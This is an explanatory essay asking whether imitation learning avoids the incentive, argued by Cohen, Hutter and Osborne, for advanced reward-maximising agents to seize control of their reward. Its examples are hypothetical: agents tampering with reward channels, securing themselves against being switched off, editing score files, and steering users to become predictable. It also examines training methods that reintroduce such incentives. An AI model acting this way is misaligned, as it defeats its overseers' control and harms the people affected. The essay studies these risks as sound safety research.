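# Does imitation learning avoid the incentive to seize reward?

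## Reward-seeking agents and learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to act by copying a demonstrator, usually a person. In reinforcement learning (RL), the main alternative, the system receives a numerical reward and selects actions for the reward they bring. An RL system that plans far enough ahead may have a reason to take control of whatever delivers its reward. Michael Cohen, who worked on the problem as a doctoral student at Oxford, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter have argued that this could become catastrophic in very capable systems, and that a system trained to copy people would have no such reason.

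### Agents, policies and reward

Suppose a firm installs a software assistant that answers letters, books travel and pays invoices. Every evening a manager types in a number between 0 and 1 for how well the day went, and the assistant's only task is to make those numbers as large as possible over time. The assistant is an agent, and its actions include sending letters and payments. Its observations are the information it receives from the post, the calendar and the bank balance. The manager's number is the reward. The agent's history is all its actions, observations and rewards so far, and its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. If an invoice is unpaid, for example, the policy might give a probability of 0.9 to paying it and 0.1 to asking the manager first.

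In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that a reward-seeking agent learns from its history how actions lead to later rewards and observations, then uses what it has learned to choose the actions it predicts will bring the most reward. Programmers can give a chess program the rules of chess, but nobody can write down the rules of an office, so an agent working there has to learn them as it goes.

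How far ahead the agent looks matters a great deal. A common objective is the discounted sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective throughout its treatment of RL. A reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one if γ is 0.5, and about 99% of it if γ is 0.999.

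Cohen argues that even if a manager tells an agent to serve the firm well instead of giving it a numerical reward, someone still has to write the program that turns that instruction into a choice of actions. He had seen no convincing proposal for such a program. Assistants built on language models now follow typed instructions, but their developers trained them to do so with a mixture of imitation and reward, so the difficulty remains, though in a different place.

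A reward also has to reach the agent by some physical route. The manager's number passes through a keyboard, a program and a cell of computer memory, and something else could alter any of these. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the reward function as a piece of code, often trained from human feedback, and points out that an agent maximising the function's output may have an incentive to change the code or the output directly. It compares this to a 1954 experiment in which researchers put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains. When Cohen and his co-authors write about intervening in the provision of reward, they mean acting on its delivery in this way instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

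### The magic box

A more familiar worry is that people reward the wrong thing. In a well-known boat-racing video game, an RL agent collected items for points and neglected the race. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way its designers did not intend. One could reply that the designers should have chosen a better score. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) rules out that reply by assuming that the designers' score is perfect.

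Their thought experiment involves a magic box that always accurately displays how good the world is on a scale from 0 to 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

The agent has to use a long record of actions and rewards to work out what the rewards depend on. One hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box. Another is that reward equals the number in front of the camera. Cohen calls the first the distal model and the second the proximal model, because the camera is closer to the agent's computation. Both fit every entry in the record, since nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

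The distal and proximal models make different predictions about one kind of future event. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and someone holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1. An agent with a long future ahead has good reason to find out which is correct, because the answer determines how it should spend all its remaining time and the test is easy to run. When it runs the test, it receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal model. The proximal model can't be refuted in a similar way because, as Cohen and colleagues stress, an agent may conclude that the sending of the reward was itself the goal, and no observation can prove it wrong.

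From then on, the agent's best plan is to maximise the number in front of the camera. Taping up the sheet of paper would not be enough, because people would notice, take it down and switch the agent off, ending its reward. Rewriting its own memory so that the reward always reads 1 would fail for the same reason. Any plan that scores well over the long run must ensure that nobody can interfere.

The agent also never treats the number as safe enough. In the interview Cohen imagines an agent that can raise its chance of full reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. A maximiser would do so, since effort matters to it only if it reduces reward. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short article for general readers in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter mention asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" as things that might damage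 the camera. More energy can always reduce those risks a little further, but people need some of the same energy to grow food, so the agent comes into conflict with them without any malice.

The office assistant has no magic box, but it faces the same ambiguity. Its rewards might track the manager's satisfaction (the distal model) or whatever number arrives from the keyboard (the proximal model). The distal model would be fairly reassuring because, as Cohen remarks, a person is unlikely to be satisfied by an agent that takes over the world, but the proximal model would not offer that reassurance.

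### What the argument assumes

The conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through one by one in the Hear This Idea interview.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen pictures an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games and cannot do well unless it works out early in each one what earns points.
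2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, and so it takes the value of information into account. Cohen does not think this inevitable, having himself designed an agent that violates it.
3. The agent does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model. A chess program probably would: "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler account than one involving a planet, a computer and a simulated game.
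4. Experiments cost the agent little. For an agent concerned only with its next few rewards this fails, because a test uses up much of the time that counts.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it enough power to secure its reward. Cohen thinks a sealed room might make this false, if the agent could only display text to an operator shut in with it and its objective covered only the time before the door opened.
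6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win. The opponent here is everyone who would like to stop it.

The third assumption is the most obvious one for designers to work on. An interviewer suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the proximal model would still fit with a small amendment, under which reward equals the number in front of the camera whenever nobody has pressed the "does not count" button. Each such amendment makes the model more complicated, and enough of them might lead the agent to disregard it. Cohen said he would like people to investigate whether that could work.

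A deeper objection is that trained systems may not aim at reward at all. The other interviewer raised it, citing Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. During training, reward determines which versions of a system survive, much as a breeder keeps the best dogs in a litter, and the dogs need not know that there is a breeder. Cohen grants that a narrow system might simply play chess without regard to reward. But he argues that a general agent must often learn on the job what it is supposed to achieve, so it has to treat some observation, such as a score on a screen or a user's "perfect, that's great", as evidence about its goal. It can then act to change that observation. The disagreement depends on how much of this learning useful systems need and on what training in fact produces, and a thought experiment cannot answer either question.

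The argument also concerns only very advanced agents. Cohen doubts that it applies to moderately capable ones, because people would switch off an agent that cannot overpower them as soon as it did anything that looked bad, so misbehaving would be a poor way to collect reward. Good behaviour from a weaker agent is therefore little evidence that a stronger one would behave well.

### Learning by copying

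Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid this problem, including imitation learning, and their concerns about each. In the interview, Cohen goes further and says that ideally everyone would stick with imitation learning.

In the office, this means the manager stops grading. An experienced clerk, the demonstrator, does the job for a year while software records the work, and the program, the imitator, then learns to do what the clerk did. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes the two approaches by whether the human expert evaluates the learner's behaviour or shows how to perform the task. Gammelli and colleagues give practical reasons for preferring demonstrations. Good rewards are hard to write, learners exploit bad ones, and letting a robot experiment freely can be expensive or unsafe.

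An imitation learner is trained on a list of pairs, each made up of a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it. The environment may well contain a reward, such as a bonus for a clerk whose work is being imitated. But in the formal set-up in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024), the learner has no access to this reward and its learning does not depend on it.

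The simplest method is behaviour cloning. Engineers collect situation-action pairs from the demonstrator and choose a model, typically a neural network, that takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. They then adjust the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the demonstrator's actions. The demonstrator need not be human. *LM-GRASP* (2026), for example, clones a search procedure for putting jobs in order. It uses a standard loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's action, averaged over all the pairs.

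In one training pair, an invoice came from an unknown supplier, and the clerk telephoned the supplier before paying. At first the model gives telephoning a probability of 0.2, so the loss on this pair is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training adjusts the parameters until the probability is 0.5, and the loss falls to −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the total probability of all other actions falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The loss would be zero if the model gave telephoning a probability of 1.

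Certainty is not the goal, though. Say the clerk telephones about seven times in ten when such an invoice arrives. Averaged over many invoices, the loss is about 0.69 if the model gives telephoning a probability of 0.5 and about 0.76 if it gives 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives exactly 0.7. So the loss pushes the model towards the clerk's own frequencies, bad habits included. Whether telephoning was a good idea appears nowhere in the calculation. (All this describes the situations on record; once the imitator acts alone, small errors can carry it into situations the clerk never faced.)

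Language models learn from human text in the same way. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the passage. If a letter reads "payment is due on" and its writer went on with "Friday", the model's loss at that point is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Friday". *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), on training agents to use the web, defines the behaviour cloning loss for a language model as the average of this quantity over the tokens of the target text. Cohen likewise treats the early GPT models as predictors of a label, the next word, from a context. When his interviewer wondered whether that amounts to acting, he replied that producing text is doing things.

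On this view, a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text, imitates a huge and varied set of demonstrators, including novelists, accountants, and people arguing on forums. The text so far indicates which sort of writer to copy. Cohen points out that ChatGPT was already more than an imitator of this kind, because its developers had trained it with a reward signal as well as on text prediction.

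Does a system that learns only by copying people lack the incentive to seize reward that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne derive for reward maximisers? If so, how much of that advantage remains when the copy is imperfect, or when developers later train the system with rewards?

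## The argument that an imitator has no reward to seize

The case that such a system lacks the incentive rests on how it chooses its actions. The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The argument of Cohen and colleagues about taking control of reward applies to agents that select actions for their expected effect on future reward.
2. An imitator selects each action with the probability that its demonstrator would take it in the same situation.
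3. So nothing in the imitator's choice rule goes up when it takes control of a reward, and the argument gives it no reason to try.

A planner with history h picks the action a that maximizes its expected discounted sum of rewards, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | h, a]. An imitator's rule contains no rewards, because it draws its action at random from π(a | h), its estimate of how likely the demonstrator is to do a after h.

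Suppose the office assistant averages 0.7 a day under its manager's grading. It could instead spend three days reprogramming the manager's keyboard, scoring 0 on those days. Afterwards there is a 90% chance that it scores 1 every day, and a 10% chance that the manager notices and it scores 0 permanently. With γ at 0.999, ordinary work is worth 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 700 and the reprogramming about 897, so a planner reprograms the keyboard. An imitator trained on the clerk's records instead estimates the probability that the clerk, with the same letter on the desk, would start reprogramming the keyboard. If that probability is one in a million, the imitator does it about once in a million such letters. A reward ten times larger would change this only if it would have made the clerk more likely to reprogram the keyboard.

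The argument allows the imitator to know about consequences. The clerk pays invoices on time because suppliers complain otherwise, so a system may have to represent those complaints to predict the clerk well. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish predicting what agents do, and what follows from it, from being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes. Consequences affect an imitator's output only through how the clerk would have responded to them.

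### Objective, motive and behaviour

Someone who says that imitators do not seize reward could mean any of three things.

- The objective claim: taking control of a reward would not improve the score by which training judges the system.
- The motive claim: the trained system contains nothing that works towards control of a reward.
- The behaviour claim: the trained system will not take control of a reward.

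The premises support the objective claim, and the other two do not follow from it.

Many different mechanisms inside a network, including ones that work like motives, could produce outputs that match the demonstrator's. If the clerk works hard in December because of a bonus, a network could predict the clerk by having something inside it that functions like wanting a bonus. Bengio and colleagues warn that language models may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation in ways that nobody specified or controls. Cohen co-wrote that paper, and its warning is compatible with his defence of imitation, since a drive copied from people should be about as strong as it is in people. A goal-seeking process that arose in training by accident would be more worrying, because nothing would tie its goals to any person's.

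Alex Turner's objection to the reward argument also depends on the gap between how a system is trained and what it aims at. If training with reward need not produce a system that aims at reward, a system trained without reward might still aim at it.

An imitator can also act like a reward-seeker without wanting anything. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, discuss a scenario from the writer Gwern Branwen in which a text imitator treats its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, then continues the way such stories usually go. They reply that a human author does not know how to conquer the world, so a faithful imitation of the author will not contain a plan that works. That seems right for conquest, but much weaker for small acts of tampering. Plenty of people know how to edit a score file, and a story about an AI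 that edits its own score might include the correct commands, which would change the score if some program runs whatever the imitator writes.

Motive without behaviour is possible as well, as with Cohen's agents that are too weak to get away with seizing their reward.

### Would a good copy of a person take control?

Cohen and Hutter's main argument is about an imitator's behaviour and makes no claim about its internals. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and they add that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation on both counts, and easy to tell from a human. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, a target that Cohen and Hutter call "fundamentally existentially safe", so they think anyone who predicts extinction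 from imitation should give a rigorous argument. They spend most of their paper replying to six such arguments. They conclude that regulators can safely treat imitators differently from long-term planning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

The argument is attractive because it would hold even if we knew little about how neural networks work inside. But it requires the imitation to be good in the situations that matter. Cohen and Hutter say that an advanced imitator will likely imitate humans well, which is reasonable to expect where there are records to learn from. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that no records exist of a person who could have taken total control, so history shows that people were unable to do it, not that they were unwilling.

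Training pushes only weakly against a behaviour that no demonstrator shows if the imitator gives it a very small probability. Suppose an imitator gives probability ε to some act that the clerk would never commit, and is otherwise perfect. Its probabilities for everything else shrink by a factor of 1 − ε, so its loss on each record rises by −ln(1 − ε), which is roughly ε when ε is small. If ε is 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.105, and training will quickly remove the act. If ε is one in a million, the loss rises by about a millionth, and it takes about a million records to give even mild evidence against this imitator.

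This may not matter much for a takeover, which would take a long series of acts, each unlike anything a clerk does. One cannot simply multiply the small probabilities of these acts, because an imitator that reads its own earlier acts in its history might assign higher probability to the later ones. But tampering with a reward could take one act, such as changing a number in a spreadsheet.

A more basic difference between tampering and extinction is that people do tamper. Clerks paid by the letter have been known to split one letter into two. The premise that no human has ever done such a thing is therefore false for tampering, and the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that an imitator will tamper about as often and as skilfully as its demonstrators did. In the magic-box story, Cohen and Hutter's argument gives good reason to doubt that an imitator would seize power to protect its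 sheet of paper, but little reason to doubt that an imitator of a dishonest clerk would hold up the paper.

That is still a large improvement. Firms have long dealt with petty cheating, and audits were invented to catch it. But a firm that runs a thousand copies of one clerk multiplies that clerk's habits by a thousand and loses whatever protection it had from employing different people.

### Prediction loss as a reward

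Although the premises treat the imitator as having no reward, it is trained to reduce its prediction loss. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen agreed that supervised learning (learning from labelled examples, as behaviour cloning does) could be described as a very short-sighted, or myopic, kind of RL, in which the system gets a reward for a correct prediction and nothing for a wrong one. In myopic RL, only the very next reward counts.

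If that description is accurate, the imitator lacks the incentive to seize reward because it is short-sighted, not because it has no reward. With γ at 0, ordinary work is worth 0.7 to the office assistant and the three-day scheme is worth 0. The claim about the objective then depends on whether the imitator is short-sighted about its loss, and on whether its outputs can affect later losses.

Once a predictor has learned that the clerk telephones unknown suppliers seven times in ten, its average loss of 0.61 on those invoices can fall further only if the clerk changes, so it would gain from making the clerk more predictable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Cohen wrote with Yoshua Bengio and others, raises this concern about any AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, since good strategies for that might involve making the world more predictable.

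An imitator could influence its demonstrator in an ordinary way. Suppose the software shows the clerk its prediction as a suggestion, such as "Telephone supplier?" A busy clerk may start to accept the suggestions.

People do seem to drift like this. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly saw an AI system's predictions about their behaviour without being told how the system made them. The system never updated its predictions, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the task because participants adapted to it. Their estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 57.6%. The experiment is evidence that predictions can make people more predictable, but not that the system had an incentive to make them so, because it never learned from its successes.

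Researchers call a prediction that changes what it predicts performative. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, splits the loss of a deployed predictor into two parts:

Loss after deployment = loss on people as they are now + (loss on people as they become − loss on people as they are now)

A predictor can lower the first part by learning about people. It can also lower the part in brackets by changing people, which the review calls steering.

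The clerk example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose a suggestion displayed with 70% confidence leaves the clerk's habits alone, while one displayed with 95% confidence leads the clerk to telephone 95% of the time. The 70% predictor is exactly right about the clerk and has a loss of 0.61. The 95% predictor is initially wrong, with a loss of about 0.93 on the existing records, but running it changes the clerk's behaviour and reduces the loss to about 0.20. The steering part is about −0.73, which more than offsets the initial error.

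Accuracy checks would not expose this, because the 95% predictor is perfectly calibrated after deployment. Events to which it gives a 95% probability happen 95% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples of predictions that are perfectly calibrated but explain none of the variation between cases. A predictor that achieves a low loss by steering some people may also be a bad guide to how others behave. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what a predictor can learn about all potential users of an app from existing users who react to its predictions. In the worst case it considers, the existing users fulfil the predictions and the wider population does the opposite. The paper proves that a predictor faces a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

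An imitator can therefore have an incentive to steer, at least in theory, but training may not lead it to act on that incentive. Researchers have tested whether it does in small systems.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners whose behaviour changes the data they receive later. They called this auto-induced distributional shift. Their example was a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can score better by understanding its readers, or by changing who its readers are and what they like.

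Krueger and colleagues distinguished between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than by chance. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. Krueger and colleagues added that the behaviour can still happen incidentally when the incentive is hidden. The objective claim and the behaviour claim differ in the same way.

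In one test of supervised learning, a learner repeatedly had to predict two random numbers, A and B. Each had an average of 0, so the best guess for both was 0. But if the learner guessed above 0.5 for B, A was always 0 on the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on B, but removes the whole variance of A from the expected error on the next round. If A varies enough, the bad guess lowers the total error in the long run. A learner passed the test if it kept guessing 0 for B.

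Learners trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, passed. This method slightly adjusts the parameters after each round to reduce the error on that round. By then the previous guess has already determined how much A varies, and adjusting the current guess can't change that. The update therefore doesn't encourage a bad guess for the benefit it brings in the next round.

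Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning learning algorithms that trains several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The loss was unchanged, but learners in large populations now often failed. A learner that happened to guess above 0.5 for B found A easier to guess, so it ranked higher and got copied. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between copying rounds.

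Another test used RL. The learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so defecting gained half a point immediately and lost a full point on the next round. The researchers set γ to 0. A learner that maximized only the current reward would always defect, which counted as a pass. Here too, a basic algorithm passed, but adding population-based training produced learners that cooperated with their future selves.

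The result most relevant to Cohen's description came from Q-learning, an RL algorithm that estimates the average reward after each action. It had no population and no copying, and γ was still 0. In three of five runs, it settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time. This happened because the learner usually repeated its last move, so its data was mostly cooperation after cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection after defection, with a reward of −½. Its estimates for the two moves came out about equal. A learner designed to be myopic may therefore still pick up longer-run effects, and Krueger and colleagues concluded that making a learner myopic is harder than it looks.

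They also built a simulated news service in which showing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner, and they changed readers' interests faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. The extra change in interests appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before it can exploit the incentive. Below that level, population-based training changed readers' interests less than ordinary training did.

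The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that makes its environment easier to predict leaves the benefit to the next learner. This brought failures close to the ordinary level in both tests, although cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten learners and copying after every round. Context swapping did not work in the news simulation.

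These were toy systems. The supervised learner consisted of two adjustable numbers, the researchers built the drift in readers' interests into the simulation, and none of the learners was trained to imitate a person. The experiments showed that changing the training procedure, without changing the loss, can turn a learner that ignores its influence on the data into one that exploits it. How often this happens in large systems is an open question.

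### Which training set-ups reward steering

An imitator's incentive to seize reward depends on whether its outputs can affect the demonstrations it will later learn from, and on whether training favours imitators whose outputs made those demonstrations easier to predict.

| Training set-up | Can outputs change later demonstrations? | Does training favour steering? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on records made beforehand | No | No |
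| Learning beside the clerk, with each update based on the current loss | Yes | Ordinary gradient descent did not in the tests by Krueger and colleagues |
| The same, with several imitators and copying of whichever later has the lowest loss | Yes | Yes, often |
| RL on total prediction accuracy over a long period | Yes | Yes, by design |

The claim about the objective is strongest for behaviour cloning on finished records, because the clerk's year of work is over and no prediction can alter it. In statistical terms, the examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is drawn separately from the same fixed source. Krueger and colleagues treat the incentive as absent in that case but present in the other set-ups, where something has to keep it hidden.

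Developers could cross from one row to another without noticing. Suppose a vendor installs ten versions of its imitator in ten offices, measures each one's error after a month and ships the best. Each version learned by ordinary gradient descent. The winner may be the version that modelled its clerk best or the one whose clerk became most predictable, and the vendor cannot tell which from the error figures.

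Bengio and colleagues would rule out this sort of comparison. They propose "consequence-invariant training", in which the real-world effects of a system's deployed outputs play no part in shaping or selecting later versions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* says this excludes choosing among saved versions of a model by errors measured after deployment. The rule establishes the objective claim but leaves the motive claim open, since the paper considers whether chance or an unintended goal-seeking process inside the network could still produce a dangerous predictor.

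The initial training of a base model belongs in the first row of the table, since people wrote the text before training began. The classification is less clear over several generations of models, because later models learn partly from text that people wrote with the help of earlier ones, and such text may be easier to predict. If developers chose between models by how predictable people's writing became after release, they would reveal an incentive for models to steer that writing. Comparing models on a fixed collection of text does not reveal this incentive.

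A predictor can influence what people do even if it has no incentive to. If a clerk follows whatever the software displays, telephoning 30% of the time when it shows 30% and 95% of the time when it shows 95%, every prediction comes true and no error pushes the software from one prediction to another. The software's initial prediction then determines how often the clerk telephones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a pure predictor in this position as effectively free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to provide. Bengio and colleagues propose that a surrounding program make that choice instead, using explicit criteria that people can audit.

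## Which training methods count as imitation

Behaviour cloning on finished records is the clearest case of imitation. Developers often also filter the records, build a reward from demonstrations, or train a model on its own outputs, and they may call all of this imitation. One can check whether the argument about reward covers a given method by looking for any training step that selects outputs by their scores. If there is such a step, it also matters how far into the future the score counts outcomes.

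The time span used to select training data matters because schemes like reprogramming the manager's keyboard bring three days of zeros before a run of 1s. A developer who trains only on the days with the best grades would discard those three days, while one who trains on the months with the best totals would keep them, since a month in which the scheme succeeds totals 27 and an ordinary month about 21.

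### Where a score enters

Supervised fine-tuning means further training of a model to reproduce chosen example outputs. Its update rule looks much like that of RL, and *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets the two side by side. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let ∇ log π(y | x) be the change in the model's parameters that raises this probability fastest. Fine-tuning moves the parameters along the average of

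∇ log π(y | x), over answers y that an expert gave,

and RL moves them along the average of

r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), over answers y that the model itself gave.

The rules differ in who produced the answers and in the reward factor r. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats fine-tuning as a special case of RL in which the answers come from a fixed dataset and every recorded step counts as equally good, with a value of 1.

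Fine-tuning on filtered answers can amount to training on a reward, even when the code contains none. Suppose a developer collects a model's own answers, deletes the wrong ones and fine-tunes on the rest. Deleting an answer has the same effect as multiplying its term in the loss by 0, so the filter acts as a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. If the model gets a question right a quarter of the time, RL with that reward gives an expected gradient in the same direction as fine-tuning on the right answers, and a quarter of the size. The match is exact only at the first step, while the kept answers still come from the current model.

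### Copying people

Behaviour cloning counts as imitation because nobody grades the demonstrator's actions before the model learns them. Pretraining a base model and supervised fine-tuning on human answers count for the same reason. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines supervised fine-tuning as behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations.

A method can train a learner on its own attempts and still count as imitation. Gavenski and colleagues call these attempts "experiences" and note that they come with a reward, which imitation methods ignore.

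Developers can also select data by score before training starts, for example by keeping only the forum posts with the most upvotes, or by paying ten people to answer each question and keeping the best answer. If people gamed the score, this selection will favour those who did. But the effect is limited, because a person still wrote every selected example, and the examples available to choose from do not change as the model changes.

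### Using a judge as the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations, then trains an agent on it. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an early version that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. In each round, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from all the strategies the agent has found so far. The agent then searches for a strategy that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. Abbeel and Ng call the classifier a reward function, but Christiano argues that their method still directly imitates the expert. The agent never outperforms the expert, and it reproduces every quirk that the classifier can measure.

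Adversarial imitation uses the same contest, with a classifier known as a discriminator. Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of decisions from the clerk, who telephones unknown suppliers 70% of the time, and from an imitator that telephones 50% of the time. A decision to telephone came from the clerk with probability 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5), or about 0.58. A decision not to telephone came from the clerk with probability 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5), or about 0.38. With these probabilities as rewards, RL makes the imitator telephone more. If it overshoots to 90%, the reward is about 0.44 for telephoning and 0.75 for not telephoning, so RL makes it telephone less. At 70%, both choices have a reward of 0.5, so RL stops changing how often the imitator telephones.

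Adversarial imitation fails the test as stated because a score selects its outputs. Training still settles at the clerk's own habits, but only because the discriminator keeps learning. If a developer froze the discriminator after the first round, an agent maximising its output would telephone every time, because telephoning scores 0.58 and the alternative scores 0.38. Inferring a reward once and then maximising it works the same way. The demonstrations help determine the reward, and the rest is ordinary RL. For example, a developer might conclude from the records that the clerk cares about paying on time, and an agent that maximises punctual payments might start changing the due dates.

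Problems can also arise when the agent cannot copy something the human does. In Christiano's example, a human player sometimes collects a star in a video game and the agent cannot learn to do so. The classifier may learn to label any player who collects a star as human. An agent trained with that classifier tries to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human. Christiano proposes that the human notice the classifier's rule and stop collecting stars.

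An agent might also tamper with the discriminator, though an agent in a video game probably can't reach it. In an office, a capable agent that planned over months and kept learning on the job could get a reward of more than 0.5 per decision by altering the discriminator, so the argument by Cohen and colleagues would apply to it even though its designers only wanted it to copy the clerk.

### Asking for a high score

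Another method attaches a score to each record. The model learns the probability of each action given the situation and the score that followed. At deployment, someone enters a high target score and the model acts accordingly.

The training is pure behaviour cloning, and the selection happens when the model is asked for a particular grade. Suppose the clerk worked 250 days and received the top grade on 12 of them, 4 times by changing the number in the manager's file. An ordinary imitator would change the number on 1.6% of days (4 of 250), but a model asked for the top grade would change it on a third of days (4 of 12).

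This is weaker than planning because the model reproduces whatever went along with high grades, whether or not it caused them. If the manager graded generously on sunny Fridays, the model will copy what the clerk happened to do on those days. It also copies only from the clerk's 250 days, unless someone asks for a score higher than any on record. But the target can just as easily be a month's total as a day's grade, and then the request selects for consequences over time.

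### Copying one's own best answers

Many developers now fine-tune models on outputs that the models produced themselves. *Aryabhata* (2025), a language model for the mathematics paper of an Indian engineering entrance exam, is a typical example. Its developers sampled four worked solutions to each question and fine-tuned the model on those with a correct final answer, starting with the questions that were easiest for it. They reserved the questions that the model never solved correctly for a later RL stage. Both stages rewarded correct answers, but the developers called only the second one RL.

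The effect is much larger if developers repeat the process. Suppose each output has a score, and let F(s) be the probability that one output of the original model scores s or less. The best of n independent outputs scores s or less only if all n of them do, which has probability F(s)ⁿ. A model that perfectly imitates the best of n therefore has the distribution function Fⁿ. Repeating the process with the new model raises Fⁿ to the power n, which gives F to the power n². After k rounds the function is F to the power nᵏ, the same as for the best of nᵏ outputs from the original model.

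Ten rounds of best-of-4 training are equivalent to taking the best of 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, samples from the original model. Half of the final model's outputs would score higher than all but about one in 1.5 million of the original's, even though each round on its own is just copying.

Suppose one in a million of the original model's outputs changes the file that holds the score, and these outputs score higher than all honest ones. The share of honest outputs starts at 0.999999, and each round raises it to the fourth power.

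| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent to the best of | Outputs that change the score file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 6% |
| 9 | 262,144 | 23% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 65% |
| 11 | 4,194,304 | 98% |

A developer who checked a few hundred outputs after the fifth round would probably find nothing wrong. The earlier imitator of the clerk, by contrast, would keep reprogramming the keyboard about once in a million letters, no matter how long it ran.

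The table shows the result of perfect copying, but results in real training will depend partly on chance. With 100,000 prompts, the first round draws 400,000 outputs, and there is only about a one-in-three chance that any of them changes the file. If none does, the fine-tuned model may stop changing the file entirely or keep a small probability of doing so, and the formula doesn't determine which.

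The compounding appears in practice. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) state the rule for repeated rounds in *BOND* and test it on a model that summarises text. When they trained the model once to match the best of 4, 8 or 16 samples, its reward levelled off, sooner for the smaller numbers. When they repeated best-of-2 or best-of-4 against a copy of the model updated every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising and the model kept moving away from where it began. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a single round brings a model only to the level of best-of-N from the starting model.

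Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-N sampling is the exact solution of an RL problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically maximise a reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(reward ÷ β), up to a constant. If outputs practically never repeat, best-of-N multiplies it by F to the power N − 1, also up to a constant. The two match if the reward is log F and β is 1 ÷ (N − 1). For best-of-4, β is a third. After ten rounds of best-of-4, β is about one in a million, so the penalty does almost nothing to keep the model near its starting point.

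Log F depends only on how an output ranks, so an absurdly high score from a glitch in the grader counts for no more than a narrow win. The method is therefore arguably a gentle kind of reward optimisation, and Sessa and colleagues conjecture that it is more robust to reward hacking than standard RLHF. Using ranks may well help against extreme scores, but training would still favour an output that ranks first by changing the score file.

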